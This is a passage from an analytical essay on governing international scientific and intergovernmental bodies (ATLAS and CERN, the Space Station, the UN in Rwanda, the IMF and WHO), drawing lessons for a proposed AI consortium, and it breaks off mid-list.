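ATLAS separates decisions about science from decisions about money. Each institute has one representative, with one vote, on the Collaboration Board. The board sets policy and elects or endorses the leaders, including a spokesperson who represents the collaboration but can't give orders to the institutes. The institutes employ and pay most of the people who do the work.

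The Resources Review Board, chaired by CERN's director of research, oversees the money. Each funding agency has a representative on the board, which monitors deliveries and approves budgets, usually by consensus. This reassures the funders, while an equal vote on policy for each institute reassures small contributors. In the 2007 table, US agencies account for 80.8 million francs and Chile for 0.1 million, yet a Chilean institute has the same vote as an American one. The United States still has many votes because it has many institutes, and its agencies can defend their financial interests on the Resources Review Board.

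Members avoid votes where they can. A proposal that narrowly wins a vote is of little use if the institutes that opposed it have to build it. According to Nordberg, managers break a problem into smaller ones, and working groups compare the alternatives and propose the most suitable. Managers steer this process but can't dictate the result. Nordberg appears to recall no votes in ATLAS over 12 years, presumably not counting elections of leaders.

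Consensus can lead to deadlock. CERN's *Memorandum of Understanding for Maintenance and Operation* (2014), which covers one of the LHC experiments, guards against this for running costs by keeping the last agreed arrangement in place if the Resources Review Board can't agree on the costs or how to share them. The detector therefore keeps running during a dispute. But under this rule, a member that already pays little has less reason to compromise, because delay keeps its payments low.

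### Weaknesses that its own physicists describe

Hoecker, who has led ATLAS as its spokesperson, says the hardest decisions come when several groups have each spent years developing a technology for the same part of the detector. Only one can be chosen, and the project still needs the support of the colleagues who lose. He says that choosing is difficult in collaborations driven by consensus, and that members need to agree on the criteria, the process and the timetable before they discuss the options.

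Nordberg recommends leaving tough decisions until the last moment that the schedule allows. This can be sensible. When physicists proposed the LHC experiments, no computers could handle the expected data. Lebrun and Taylor (2017), in *Managing the Laboratory and Large Projects*, describe how the experiments put off buying equipment while computers became cheaper and more powerful. But waiting wastes money when the alternatives are custom-built parts, because several teams keep developing designs that the collaboration won't use. Hoecker also complains that researchers often move from development to large-scale production too late, and that searching for a perfect solution can delay or endanger delivery.

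Reviews are another weak point. Independent experts regularly check the experiments' progress, and Lebrun and Taylor give the LHC's review committee much of the credit for how well the detectors worked. But Hoecker thinks reviewers too rarely recommend stopping or restructuring a project that is poorly justified or unlikely to succeed. Lebrun and Taylor also say that reviews can dilute responsibility. Reviewers of the accelerator's design missed a weakness in the electrical connections between its magnets, which led to a serious accident in September 2008.

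ATLAS is evidence that consensus and peer review are good at helping willing partners finish a project, but much weaker evidence that they can make a partner stop. A physics collaboration can tolerate being unable to stop a partner, since the usual result is wasted money or a late component. A body whose job includes telling members that a product is too dangerous to release would need stronger powers.

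### Why members deliver

Lebrun and Taylor think it would have been impractical, perhaps impossible, to draw up binding contracts for the LHC experiments. National agencies fund the institutes in different ways, and some approve the money only one year at a time. Such an agency can't honestly guarantee a component six years ahead, so under the memoranda it promises its best effort instead. Lebrun and Taylor admit that the success of this arrangement may seem surprising.

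Members have strong reasons to keep non-binding promises. A muon chamber is nearly useless outside the detector it was built for, and it can't produce any physics until most of the detector's other components are in place. Institutes want access to the data, and researchers want their names on the papers. Colleagues in the field quickly find out who is late. These pressures work best on people who expect to collaborate again, and some physicists have worked on the LHC experiments since the mid-1980s.

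The maintenance and operation memorandum adds some pressure. A funding agency that wants to leave must give 18 months' notice and negotiate reasonable compensation. If a member fails to contribute, the collaboration tries to settle the matter first, and then the Resources Review Board does. The defaulter may face "specific action", which the memorandum does not define. Members share common running costs according to how many of their scientists with doctorates are entitled to sign the papers, which discourages institutes from padding the author list. ATLAS costs about 21 million francs a year to operate, or roughly 7,000 francs for each of its 2,900 authors.

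### The binding rules underneath

The non-binding ATLAS memorandum depends on other documents that are binding. The most basic of these is the CERN Convention, a treaty that came into force in 1954. It commits the member states to fund a laboratory for pure research, keep it out of military work and make its results generally available. Each of the 25 member states has two delegates on the CERN Council, which approves the programme and budget. Members pay in proportion to national income, under a formula that keeps any one state's share below 25 percent.

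Above the treaty are the General Conditions, CERN's rules for institutes that take part in its experiments. Wells calls them the legally binding basis for participation and notes that CERN last updated them in December 2020. The earlier text from CERN (2008) shows how they support the memorandum. It first says that the memorandum is not legally binding and then, in the next article, that the General Conditions are. They require each institute to:

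- supply the equipment it has undertaken to provide, in working order and on the agreed timetable;
- leave this equipment available to the experiment until CERN declares the experiment complete, although the institute still owns it;
- help to maintain and operate the detector.

If members can't settle a dispute amicably, any party to it can take it to the president of the CERN Council, whose decision is final and binding. The General Conditions turn at least part of a best-effort promise into a duty, so ATLAS doesn't run on trust alone.

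This duty has limits. The General Conditions mostly exempt the parties from liability for one another's losses, so an institute that delivers late would not normally owe damages. The president could order an institute to deliver a component but could not make a parliament pay for it. In practice, the rule on equipment probably matters most, because it prevents a disgruntled institute from removing a working part of the detector and using it to bargain.

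### How much of the success belongs to CERN

Wells, speaking at the same 2026 event as Voss, gave three reasons why CERN has lasted for more than 70 years. Its convention commits states for longer than any one government stays in office. Its older accelerators still feed particles into the newer ones, so each generation of machines builds on the last. And its staff and users are committed to the science. The ATLAS memorandum benefits from all three, but they don't come from the memorandum itself.

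CERN supplies the experiments with particle beams, floor space, cranes, insurance, safety services and help with purchasing, most of it free. Its employees serve as the experiments' technical coordinators and resource managers. Lebrun and Taylor say CERN contributed only about 20 percent of the value of the LHC detectors, and in the ATLAS funding table its share is 13 percent. Both figures leave out much of what CERN provides as host, an organisational framework that Lebrun and Taylor call crucial to the experiments' success.

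They also describe something close to a test of whether a central team matters. For earlier detectors, CERN had usually designed and bought the large magnets itself, or at least kept some oversight. For the LHC experiments, it tried to leave magnet design and the supervision of suppliers entirely to outside institutes. This caused problems with the magnets of all four major experiments, and CERN had to take closer control again. The partners' goals and the non-binding form had not changed, but the projects had lacked a competent central team.

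CERN also relied much less on shared work for the accelerator than for the detectors. Outside laboratories delivered about 80 percent of the value of the large experiments but only about 15 percent of the accelerator's hardware. Lebrun and Taylor attribute this mainly to the kind of work, since a detector divides into packages that a university group can build, while an accelerator needs tunnels and large numbers of identical components from industry. They think that funding a future accelerator through the host laboratory would probably be cheaper and less risky. Even physicists who admire the shared-work model, then, would not use it for every project. It suits those that divide into separate pieces.

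Still, the memorandum made it easier for countries outside CERN to take part than the treaty would have. The United States, Japan, Canada and Russia were not CERN member states, yet together they pledged nearly a third of the cost of ATLAS. Joining a treaty organisation can be slow, and in the United States it requires the Senate's approval. The memorandum let American agencies take part without that approval and let small countries join for a hundred thousand francs.

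Womersley (2019), in *Building scientific resilience*, argues for a treaty. He chaired the board planning the Square Kilometre Array, a giant radio telescope. The board concluded that only an intergovernmental organisation could assure contributors that none of the others would back out over several decades. He considers charities and university consortia quick to set up but risky. Two large American telescope projects led by universities had started, but by 2019 they seemed to need federal involvement to succeed. Womersley also warns that too much stability can become rigidity, and he likes that the telescope's treaty allows contributions in kind. His position resembles how ATLAS works in one way, since both combine deliverables with a treaty organisation.

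ATLAS attracted so many contributors through its memorandum, but they could rely on the project for decades largely because CERN hosted it. Anyone who proposes a "CERN for AI" would need to say what will serve as the host.

### The Space Station's treaty and barter

The International Space Station also runs on contributions in kind, but its partners put more of the arrangement into a treaty, a binding intergovernmental agreement that fifteen governments signed in 1998. Under that agreement, NASA has a memorandum with each of the Russian, European, Japanese and Canadian space agencies that sets out who provides which parts and how the agencies run the station together. Further arrangements cover particular exchanges.

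Under the treaty, the partners must keep payments between them to a minimum and may barter. Europe, for example, supplied equipment, including two of the station's connecting modules, in exchange for an American shuttle launch of its Columbus laboratory. It later covered part of its share of the running costs by flying cargo to the station.

Even under the International Space Station's binding treaty, each government's funding depends on approval by its parliament or congress, and a partner can leave with one year's notice. The treaty mainly provides law for a place that has none of its own. It settles which country has jurisdiction over each module, who can prosecute a crime on board and who owns an invention made there. The partners also waive most claims against one another for damage. The ATLAS memorandum doesn't have to deal with such matters because the CERN Convention, the General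 Conditions and the law of the host countries already do.

### CERN's break with Russia

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested whether shared work could hold a scientific collaboration together when its members' governments were in conflict. About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked with CERN at the time. Russia was an observer at CERN and did not have a member state's vote. Its agencies had pledged 20.7 million francs to the construction of ATLAS, about 4 percent of the total.

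The CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022 and ruled out new collaborations. Later that month it stopped new Russian-affiliated scientists from getting contracts with the laboratory. Existing work continued under restrictions. The cooperation agreement with Russia ran for five years and renewed automatically unless one side gave six months' written notice. CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) records that the Council next declared its intention to let the agreement end, which required the votes of two thirds of all member states.

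Cooperation with Belarus ended on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024, as the CERN Council had confirmed in December 2023 (CERN 2023). The Council also terminated the memoranda that let Russian institutes take part in experiments, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*. Each funding agency has its own memorandum with CERN, so CERN could end Russia's without reopening anyone else's. The member governments made the decision, and the institutes that had worked with the Russians for decades had no vote on it.

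CERN let scientists of Russian nationality stay if they worked for an institute elsewhere. It also kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international organisation in Dubna, near Moscow. Critics pointed out that Russia supplied nearly 80 percent of JINR's budget and 93 percent of its employees. In June 2024 a proposal to end that agreement failed to get the support of two thirds of the Council. Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* reports that many countries abstained and only Hungary clearly opposed ending it.

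The voting rule probably decided the outcome. Ending the agreement required a two-thirds majority, so every abstention helped to preserve it. If renewal had required two thirds, the same abstentions could have ended it. JINR's cooperation continues only in a reduced form, with no new joint projects and no newcomers.

Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that about 90 scientists found posts with institutes in Europe or the United States and could stay at CERN. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to the data for a year. CERN and its partners had to make up 2.3 million francs a year in running costs and 50 million francs' worth of equipment for upgrades. ATLAS moved tasks and know-how to other institutes. Joachim Mnich, CERN's research director, thought the transfer had worked in most cases but that some science might suffer. Research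 Professional News' *Preparation of Large Hadron Collider upgrade will be affected, say experiment heads* reports that the heads of the four large LHC experiments had expected clear effects on the upgrade.

Contributions in kind gave uneven protection. The CMS detector contains brass that Russia made from more than a million old Soviet navy shell casings and delivered in 2002 and 2003, and Russia could not easily take it back after a later dispute. But CMS lost the equipment that Russia had promised and not yet delivered.

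The most bitter dispute inside the collaborations was over names on papers. Some members' home institutions and governments had imposed their own sanctions. DESY, a large German laboratory, for example, banned publications with co-authors from Russian institutes. LHC papers name everyone in the collaboration, so members under such a ban could not sign alongside their Russian colleagues. The large experiments put their publications on hold, according to *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* (2023).

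It took about a year to find a solution. The slides *Author list in publications* (Parsamyan and Tessarotto, 2023) record that the boards of the four large LHC experiments voted jointly on three options in February 2023. Under the option with the most support, Russian and Belarusian scientists kept their names on the papers, but a phrase about "an institute covered by a cooperation agreement with CERN" replaced the name of their employer, and the papers stopped thanking Russian funders. Journals received the full list of institutes privately. Belle II, an experiment outside CERN, instead removed everyone's affiliation so that its Russian members did not stand out.

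The vote is revealing because these collaborations normally avoid voting. Physicists can usually settle a technical dispute by testing the alternatives, but no test could show how to treat a colleague whose institute supported a war.

Physicists still disagree about whether the break was faithful to CERN's purpose. Van Mechelen (2023), in *Science4Peace in difficult times*, speaks for a group of scientists who oppose sanctions on research, and he questions using peaceful cooperation as a political tool. The Council drew the opposite conclusion from the same founding history, recalling that states had created CERN to bring nations together and declaring that aggression ran against the organisation's values. Both sides can find support in the convention, so its purpose clause could not settle the matter.

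Other joint projects with Russia continued. The Space Station relied on its Russian segment for most of the thrust that kept it in orbit and on its American segment for much of its power. Russian officials announced in July 2022 that Russia would leave after 2024, but in 2023 it agreed to stay until 2028. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia still has a role in ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, despite EU sanctions. ITER's treaty runs for 35 years, and a member that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost.

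The difference between a treaty and a memorandum may not fully explain why the station partnership held and CERN's did not, because the projects also differed in how much the partners needed Russia and how easily they could end the relationship. CERN could afford to replace Russia's contribution, and its agreement had an expiry date, while the station's partners could not quickly replace the Russian segment. The evidence therefore supports a narrower case for shared work. Mutual dependence can keep rivals together when it is strong on both sides, but it gives little protection to a partner that contributes 4 percent once governments decide that the partnership has to end.

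## The case that staff keep a body alive and pull it off course

The staff account holds that permanent staff are hard to do without because they deal with a body's business every day, while delegates meet a few times a year. Staff know the body's rules, its files and who promised what. When CERN left the design of the detectors' magnets to outside institutes, for example, the work went badly until CERN took closer control again. The same daily work and knowledge also let staff take a body somewhere its founders never meant it to go.

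### How staff keep a body alive

Staff can propose compromises that no member could. By late 1991, governments had spent five years negotiating new trade rules under the GATT and were deadlocked. That December Arthur Dunkel, the head of the GATT secretariat, issued a complete draft agreement. He and the officials chairing the talks wrote their own terms where governments could not agree. Governments argued over the draft for two more years, but much of it ended up in the agreements that created the WTO. If the United States had written the same draft, its rivals would probably have dismissed it as partisan.

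Staff also find new work when a mandate is about to run out. The UN General Assembly set up the office of the UN High Commissioner for Refugees (UNHCR) in 1951 for only three years. That year's refugee convention covered people who had fled because of events before 1 January 1951. About 200,000 Hungarians fled after Soviet troops crushed an uprising in 1956. UNHCR's legal adviser, Paul Weis, argued that the convention covered them because the causes of their flight went back to the communist takeover of the 1940s. A protocol removed the date in 1967. The General Assembly kept renewing the office until 2003, when it dropped the office's time limit too. Weis's reading kept the office useful, though his argument might have failed if Western governments had not wanted to help the Hungarians.

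*The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (Barnett and Finnemore, 1999) states that existing organisations were also creating most new international organisations by the late 1990s.

Strange (1998), in *Why do International Organisations Never Die?*, criticised some scholars for being too kind to secretariats that mainly perpetuate themselves. In her account, officials live in symbiosis with member governments, which lets the officials survive many local problems. If she is right, officials defending their organisation need only enough ministries to find it useful, and rarely have to defeat the governments that pay for it.

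Even so, staff can't always save their organisation. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, discuss the League of Nations and the International Refugee Organization, two large bodies that governments dissolved, and suggest that officials may lack the means to respond to a threat. Organisations with more staff tend to live longer, but this may be partly because governments hire more staff for bodies they already intend to keep.

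### Oligarchy and displaced goals

In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels asked why socialist parties that preached democracy had leaders whom the members could hardly remove. His main example was the German Social Democratic Party. Thousands of members can't settle daily business in a meeting, so they elect delegates and hire officials. The officials learn to draft, bargain and speak in public, and they control the party's money and newspapers. Most members are busy or grateful and let the officials run the party. In time the officials' salaries and standing depend on the party's survival, so they avoid anything that might lead the state to ban it. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy.

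*Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, found an exception to the law in an American printers' union, where two organised parties competed for office and regularly replaced the leaders. Few other unions worked this way, but the case suggests that an organised opposition can offset the officials' advantages. Members of a consortium also start from a stronger position than Michels's party workers, because governments and large AI developers employ their own experts. Staff would have the greatest advantage over small members that can't afford to check the staff's work.

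Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) describes officials who gave up part of their purpose to protect the rest. Congress had created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, control floods, produce electricity and develop a poor region. Private power companies fought it, and many local leaders distrusted it because it was a federal agency. TVA's managers responded with a doctrine of working through local institutions, and handed much of the farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges, which had close ties to better-off farmers and their main lobby. Selznick called this co-optation, which means taking outsiders into an organisation's policy-making to avert a threat to its stability or existence.

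These allies helped protect the electricity programme but also changed the agency. TVA's agricultural staff sided with the colleges against other federal agencies, including one that helped poor tenant farmers. TVA retreated from its policy of keeping broad strips of land around its reservoirs public. Black farmers got little from the programme.

In this pattern, which sociologists call goal displacement, a means such as keeping allies or following a procedure becomes an end in itself. Robert Merton had described it in 1940 among officials so well trained to follow rules that they obeyed them even when this defeated the rules' purpose. Selznick's case is harder to judge, because without the colleges' support, opponents might have destroyed the whole agency, and TVA still runs its dams today. Congress could hardly have banned such deals in advance, because winning local cooperation was part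 of TVA's job.

### Rules that defeat their purpose

Barnett and Finnemore build on the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that bureaucracies draw power from impersonal rules and expert knowledge. Officials have most influence when others see them as neutral technicians. The World Bank, for example, has shaped development policy far more than its share of aid money would suggest, because for decades it attracted many of the leading experts. But the same rules and expertise can lead staff to undermine an organisation's stated goals. Barnett and Finnemore call such failures pathologies and describe five kinds:

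- Procedures become goals. UN officials came to treat elections as the sign of a successful mission, and held some despite evidence that they were premature. In Bosnia, elections ratified the ethnic cleansing that outsiders had intervened to prevent.
- Staff apply one remedy everywhere. Critics say that in the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s the IMF prescribed roughly what it had prescribed in Latin America, including budget cuts, although the Asian governments had not overspent.
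- Exceptions become normal. Each departure from a rule looks small, and later staff may not know that anyone once thought it dangerous. Diane Vaughan found this at NASA in the years before the space shuttle Challenger exploded.
- Staff lose touch with outsiders. A World Bank report on Lesotho described a country that historians and geographers would barely recognise, but whose problems the Bank knew how to solve.
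- Departments pursue incompatible aims. UNHCR's protection lawyers defended refugees' right not to go home, while its regional bureaus were readier to risk a return that would satisfy governments or help a peace agreement.

Barnett and Finnemore expect these failures to be worst where the mission is vague, where staff get little feedback on results, and where one profession dominates. They describe tendencies and offer examples instead of a systematic test. They knew of no study that had looked for normalised exceptions in an international organisation.

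Their own candidate was UNHCR. Before 1980, it insisted that refugees go home only by choice and only when it was safe. Commentators say it then gradually relaxed these conditions as it began, in its manuals and resolutions, to weigh refugees' safety against aims such as peace building. In the 1990s Bangladesh sent Rohingya refugees back to Myanmar, and from 1994 UNHCR took an active part. Taylor concludes that these returns were neither freely chosen nor safe, and Dock (2020) calls them premature. A paper that UNHCR itself published quotes Barnett's view that the returns pushed the idea of voluntary repatriation to its limits. But Bangladesh's government ran the programme, so UNHCR's habits only partly explain the returns.

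### From mandate to failure in Rwanda

*Rules for the World*, by Barnett and Finnemore, also examines the UN's failure during the 1994 Rwandan genocide. The steps from rule to failure are unusually clear because an independent inquiry for the UN (1999) had access to the cables between the peacekeepers and headquarters in New York.

In August 1993 Rwanda's government and the rebels it had been fighting signed a peace agreement that called for an international force to guarantee security throughout the country and help recover illegal weapons. In October the Security Council approved a narrower mandate. It left out the recovery of weapons and required the peacekeepers to contribute to security in the capital, Kigali, within a weapons-secure area that the two parties would establish. Officials planned a traditional peacekeeping operation, in which neutral troops help two willing sides carry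 out an agreement.

On 11 January 1994 the force's commander, Roméo Dallaire, cabled New York about an informant who trained militiamen. The man had orders to register all Tutsi in Kigali and suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes, and that the militia planned to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw its troops. He offered to reveal a weapons cache. Dallaire admitted the offer might be a trap, but he planned to act within 36 hours.

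Headquarters refused, saying the operation clearly went beyond the mandate. Officials there told Dallaire and the UN's political representative to take the information to Rwanda's president, whose party had links to the militia. After the meetings, the party's chairman reportedly ordered weapons to be distributed faster.

In February, Dallaire again pressed headquarters for permission to seize weapons. It replied by quoting the resolution's phrase about an area "established by" the parties and insisted that peacekeepers could only support the local police. Officials could have read the mission's powers more broadly. Human Rights Watch notes that the peacekeepers could use force against attempts to stop them from doing their duty, and were directed to use it when others were in mortal danger. Dallaire's draft rules of engagement explicitly covered ethnic killings, but headquarters never formally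 answered his request to approve them.

On 6 April attackers shot down the president's plane, and the mass killing began within hours. The next day Rwandan soldiers murdered Belgian peacekeepers, and Belgium withdrew its contingent, which the informant had said was the militia's aim. UN staff, the mission's leaders and Council members kept trying to restore a ceasefire between two armies, although one side was exterminating civilians. The United Nations inquiry called this a costly error of judgement. About 800,000 people died in roughly 100 days.

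The staff's share of the blame is hard to separate from the members'. The inquiry held the Secretariat mainly responsible for the UN's weak analysis, and said that the whole Council should have received the warnings that the mission shared with Belgium, France and the United States. But those three governments did little in response. The Council had also cut arms recovery from the mandate. When it later raised the force's authorised strength to 5,500, officials begged for troops for weeks with little success.

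*Eyewitness to a Genocide* (Barnett 2002) argues that the UN's indifference came from reasoned choices with a moral basis, not from incompetence or cynicism. *Global Governance and Genocide in Rwanda* (2002), a review of Barnett's book and two others, finds the UN responsible but says the books are also devastating about the leaders of the most powerful states. Staff probably could not have stopped the genocide without more troops, but they could have approved the search for weapons in January and told the full Council what they knew.

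### Procedures as controls

Political scientists also study this problem with a simpler model that treats staff as agents of a principal, such as a legislature or a consortium's members.

*Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), by Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, argues that legislatures exert much of their control over agencies in advance, through procedures that look like neutral rules of fairness. McCubbins and colleagues reason that watching an agency closely is expensive and that its decisions are hard to reverse, because those who benefit will defend them and the legislators who wrote the law may no longer agree on a correction.

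A US agency, for example, usually has to announce a proposed rule, invite comments, consider the evidence and explain its decision. This slows the agency down and alerts the people affected, who can complain to legislators before the rule becomes final, so legislators don't have to watch everything themselves. Legislators can also design the procedures to favour the groups that supported the law, for instance by deciding who has to prove what. If those groups later want something different, the agency will feel pressure to change even without a new law.

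The evidence for this theory is mixed. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined a reform of doctors' fees under Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. The agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to those the reform was supposed to help. Woods surveyed administrators in US states and found that those whose agencies had to analyse the costs, risks or economic effects of their rules saw elected politicians as less influential. Perceptions are an imperfect measure of influence, but a duty to produce analysis may strengthen the people who know how to do it.

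### A vote among five members

A small example shows how voting rules affect what staff can do. Suppose five members must decide how strict a test should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. They want 0, 2, 4, 7 and 10, and each prefers outcomes closer to its own number. Staff choose a level, and members can replace it with any other if enough of them vote to.

If three votes are enough to overturn the staff's choice, 4 is the only choice that will last. When staff choose 5, the members at 0, 2 and 4 vote to lower it to 4. When staff choose 3, the members at 4, 7 and 10 vote to raise it. No change from 4 can get three votes, because only two members want a lower number and only two want a higher one.

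If a change needs four votes, staff have much more room and can choose anything from 2 to 7. At 7, three members want a lower number and one wants a higher number, so neither side has four votes. At 7.5, the member at 7 joins those at 0, 2 and 4, and together they can bring the policy down to 7. The same reasoning makes 2 the lower limit. If all five must agree, staff can choose anything from 0 to 10, since any change would make at least one member worse off.

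| Votes needed to overturn staff | Policies that are safe | What staff who want 9 will choose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | only 4 | 4 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 to 7 | 7 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 to 10 | 9 |

More generally, suppose *n* members line up from the lowest number to the highest, and overturning a policy takes *k* votes, where *k* is more than half of *n*. The safe range runs from the position of member *n* − *k* + 1 to the position of member *k*. With five members and four votes, it runs from the second member to the fourth.

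This assumes that members see exactly what staff have done and that voting is no burden to them. Suppose instead that members vote for a change only if they gain more than one point from it. Staff can then choose anything from 3 to 5, even under majority rule. If members can't tell how strict the test is, the range is even wider.

### Protection from later members

Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle replied to McCubbins and colleagues in 1989 that procedures which keep an agency responsive to one legislature will also make it responsive to the next. In 1992, Shepsle described this as a trade-off between bureaucratic drift and coalitional drift.

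The five-member example shows why it is hard to avoid. Suppose the member that wanted 2 gets a new government that wants 8, so the five positions become 0, 4, 7, 8 and 10. Under majority rule, the only safe policy moves from 4 to 7, whatever the staff want. If the charter requires four votes, the old policy of 4 survives, because only three members want a higher number. But staff who want 9 can now choose 8. The four-vote rule therefore protects the founders' policy from later members only as long as the staff want to keep it.

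*A Race for the Regs* (MacDonald and McGrath, 2019) argues that deadlines may limit both kinds of drift. When one party controls both Congress and the presidency, it has less reason to fear the agencies, but it knows that it will eventually lose power. A deadline makes an agency write the rules while that party is still in office. The founders of a consortium could likewise require its first technical standards within two years, but they would have to live with any mistakes the staff made in the rush.

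Founders can also require staff to get approval before a policy takes effect. Suppose the original five members start at 0, with no test, and stay there until they approve something else. If approval takes three votes, staff who want 9 must win over the member at 4, who prefers anything below 8 to no test, so they can get almost 8. If it takes four votes, they need the member at 2 and can get almost 4. If it takes five, the member at 0 blocks any test. A high threshold therefore gives staff freedom when members must vote to overrule them, but restrains staff when they need approval first. The drawback of requiring approval first is that the body may do nothing.

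The model's weakest assumption is that staff want 9. Barnett and Finnemore object that such models have to specify in advance what officials want. Many officials at NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe opposed the expansion of their own organisations, contrary to the common guess that officials want bigger budgets and more territory. Professional training and arguments among colleagues also shape what staff want, so founders can influence drift through whom they hire as well as through voting rules.

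It can also be unclear what staff are drifting away from. *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project* jokingly defines a legislature as a body with no head and 535 bellies, one for each member of Congress. In the example, the founders had five aims, and 4 was only the policy that no majority would overturn. If members vote on two issues at once, there may be no such policy, because majorities can keep replacing one policy with another. Staff can then honestly disagree with members about what the founders intended.

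### What the remedies cost

Term limits stop officials from building their careers around one organisation. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the global ban on them, generally limits staff to seven years, but has made exceptions because it needed experienced inspectors. Officials who know they must leave may also go easy on a government or company that could hire them next. Exceptions to a rule can also become normal more easily once the people who remember why it existed have left. Limiting the terms of senior managers while keeping long-serving specialists would avoid some of these problems, but the specialists would have an advantage over each new manager.

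Outside evaluation can counter staff's isolation, but it is slow. The Rwanda inquiry reported more than five years after the genocide. Staff can also steer a review. Barnett and Finnemore cite an observer who thought the UN had arranged its conferences on the lessons of Somalia so that nothing damaging could come out. An evaluator needs a separate budget, access to internal records and the right to publish. Even then, evaluators from the same profession as the staff may share their blind spots, while those from other professions may misunderstand technical work. Members also have to accept that confidential information may leak.

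Reporting duties take fewer resources, but members depend on staff to decide what goes into the reports. Dallaire's warnings reached UN headquarters in detail, but the Security Council did not receive that detail. A rule that certain warnings must go directly to every member would have helped more than another periodic report, though members would also receive false alarms and sources would have less protection. If members demand reports on everything, staff will spend their time writing them, and important warnings will be easier to miss.

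Budget renewal makes staff show that their work is worth paying for, and it lets members stop a programme without amending the charter. It also makes everyone plan for the shorter term. In March 1994 the UN Secretary-General recommended extending the Rwanda mission for six months, but key Security Council members were reluctant and the Council approved slightly less than four. Continued support depended on progress with the peace agreement. The Secretary-General had already told Rwanda's president that the UN would withdraw without it, and when he met the president's envoy on 1 March he spoke only about the political deadlock. Pressure to justify the mission probably made it harder to focus on the preparations for mass killing. Frequent renewal also gives more power to whoever provides the money.

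### When drift is useful

Staff who depart from their instructions may be right to do so. In *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations*, Cortell and Peterson use the WTO and the World Health Organization (WHO) to argue that states' purposes don't fully explain such bodies, because officials matter too. In 2003, during the outbreak of the lung disease SARS, WHO officials advised people to postpone travel to several places, including Hong Kong and Toronto. The existing health regulations gave them no clear power to give such advice, and Canada protested. Two years later, the members adopted new regulations that let WHO's head issue temporary recommendations and let staff act on unofficial reports of disease.

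UNHCR's treatment of the Hungarians was similar. Its lawyer argued that the cutoff date did not exclude them, and governments later removed the date. In both cases staff acted openly, and members who knew what they had done changed the rules to match. This is better evidence of useful adaptation than members' silence, because under a unanimity rule a policy at 9 can survive even if four of the five members want a lower number.

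A charter could therefore let staff depart from established practice in an emergency, but end the new practice after a year unless members vote to keep it. If a simple majority were enough to keep it, staff and a few like-minded members could change the body's direction over a series of emergencies, but a high threshold would let a small minority end a practice that had saved lives.

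## The case that powerful members and funders bend the rules

According to the power account, staff have less freedom than they seem to, because officials who stray too far from what the largest members want can lose their budget. A charter may give every member an equal vote while the members that have the most money and need the body least settle the important cases in private.

### How the United States steers the IMF

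The United States can veto amendments to the IMF's charter but not its loans. In *Controlling Institutions*, the political scientist Randall Stone argues that it can still control lending because the IMF has two sets of rules. The formal rules govern ordinary business, and the informal ones let the leading state take over when it cares a great deal about the outcome.

At the IMF, staff negotiate a loan with the borrowing government, the managing director proposes it, and the Executive Board approves it, usually without a vote. A powerful government therefore needs to persuade only the managing director, before the other members see the proposal. Stone (2013) points out that many organisations never vote or are almost always unanimous, so theories of majority voting do little to explain who has influence in them.

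The rescue of Mexico during its currency crisis is a clear example. On 31 January 1995 President Clinton announced a package that included $17.8 billion from the IMF, more than double what the IMF had been planning to lend. The IMF's board approved the loan the next day. Several European directors abstained, partly because they had so little time to examine it.

More systematic evidence comes from Stone's *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, which used the IMF's own records of its loan conditions. It found that American influence reduced the range of conditions, but only for countries that mattered to the United States and were vulnerable enough to ask for its help. In ordinary cases the IMF had broad authority to set the terms. Influence can also add conditions. During South Korea's loan talks in 1997, a senior US Treasury official flew to Seoul, and the final terms opened Korean financial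 markets in ways the US government had wanted for years.

Stone argues that weaker members accept an occasional override because they would lose more if the powerful state left. A state with good alternatives can't credibly promise to obey a rule that hurts it badly, so it would leave if the rules gave it no way out.

Suppose a body makes ten decisions a year. A small member gains 2 from each decision that follows the rules and loses 6 from each that the powerful state overrides. Without the powerful state, each decision would be worth 1 to the small member, or 10 a year. With one override a year, the small member gets 12, so it tolerates the override. With two, it gets 4 and would be better off if the powerful state left.

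The powerful state therefore has to intervene sparingly, and Stone warns that abusing its interventions undermines an organisation's legitimacy and usefulness. Events in Asia after 1997 fit this warning. Governments there built up large currency reserves, and in 2000 they agreed to lend to one another through the Chiang Mai Initiative, although a borrower still needed an IMF programme to draw most of the money.

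The weak point in Stone's argument is the claim that less powerful members accept the arrangement. A government that is running out of foreign currency will take a loan on almost any terms, so it may remain a member only because it cannot borrow elsewhere.

### Earmarked money at the World Health Organization

A funder can change what a body does without touching its decisions. WHO's manual distinguishes assessed contributions, which are the members' dues, from voluntary contributions. WHO can spend core voluntary contributions as it likes, but must spend specified ones on a purpose that the donor has chosen. The effect builds up in stages:

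1. The World Health Assembly, in which each member state has one vote, approves a programme and a budget for two years.
2. Dues cover only part of the budget, so staff ask donors for the rest.
3. Donors choose which parts of the programme to pay for.
4. Popular programmes fill up while others stay short, and staff can't move earmarked money between them.
5. Staff whose posts depend on a grant have a reason to design the next project around that donor's interests.

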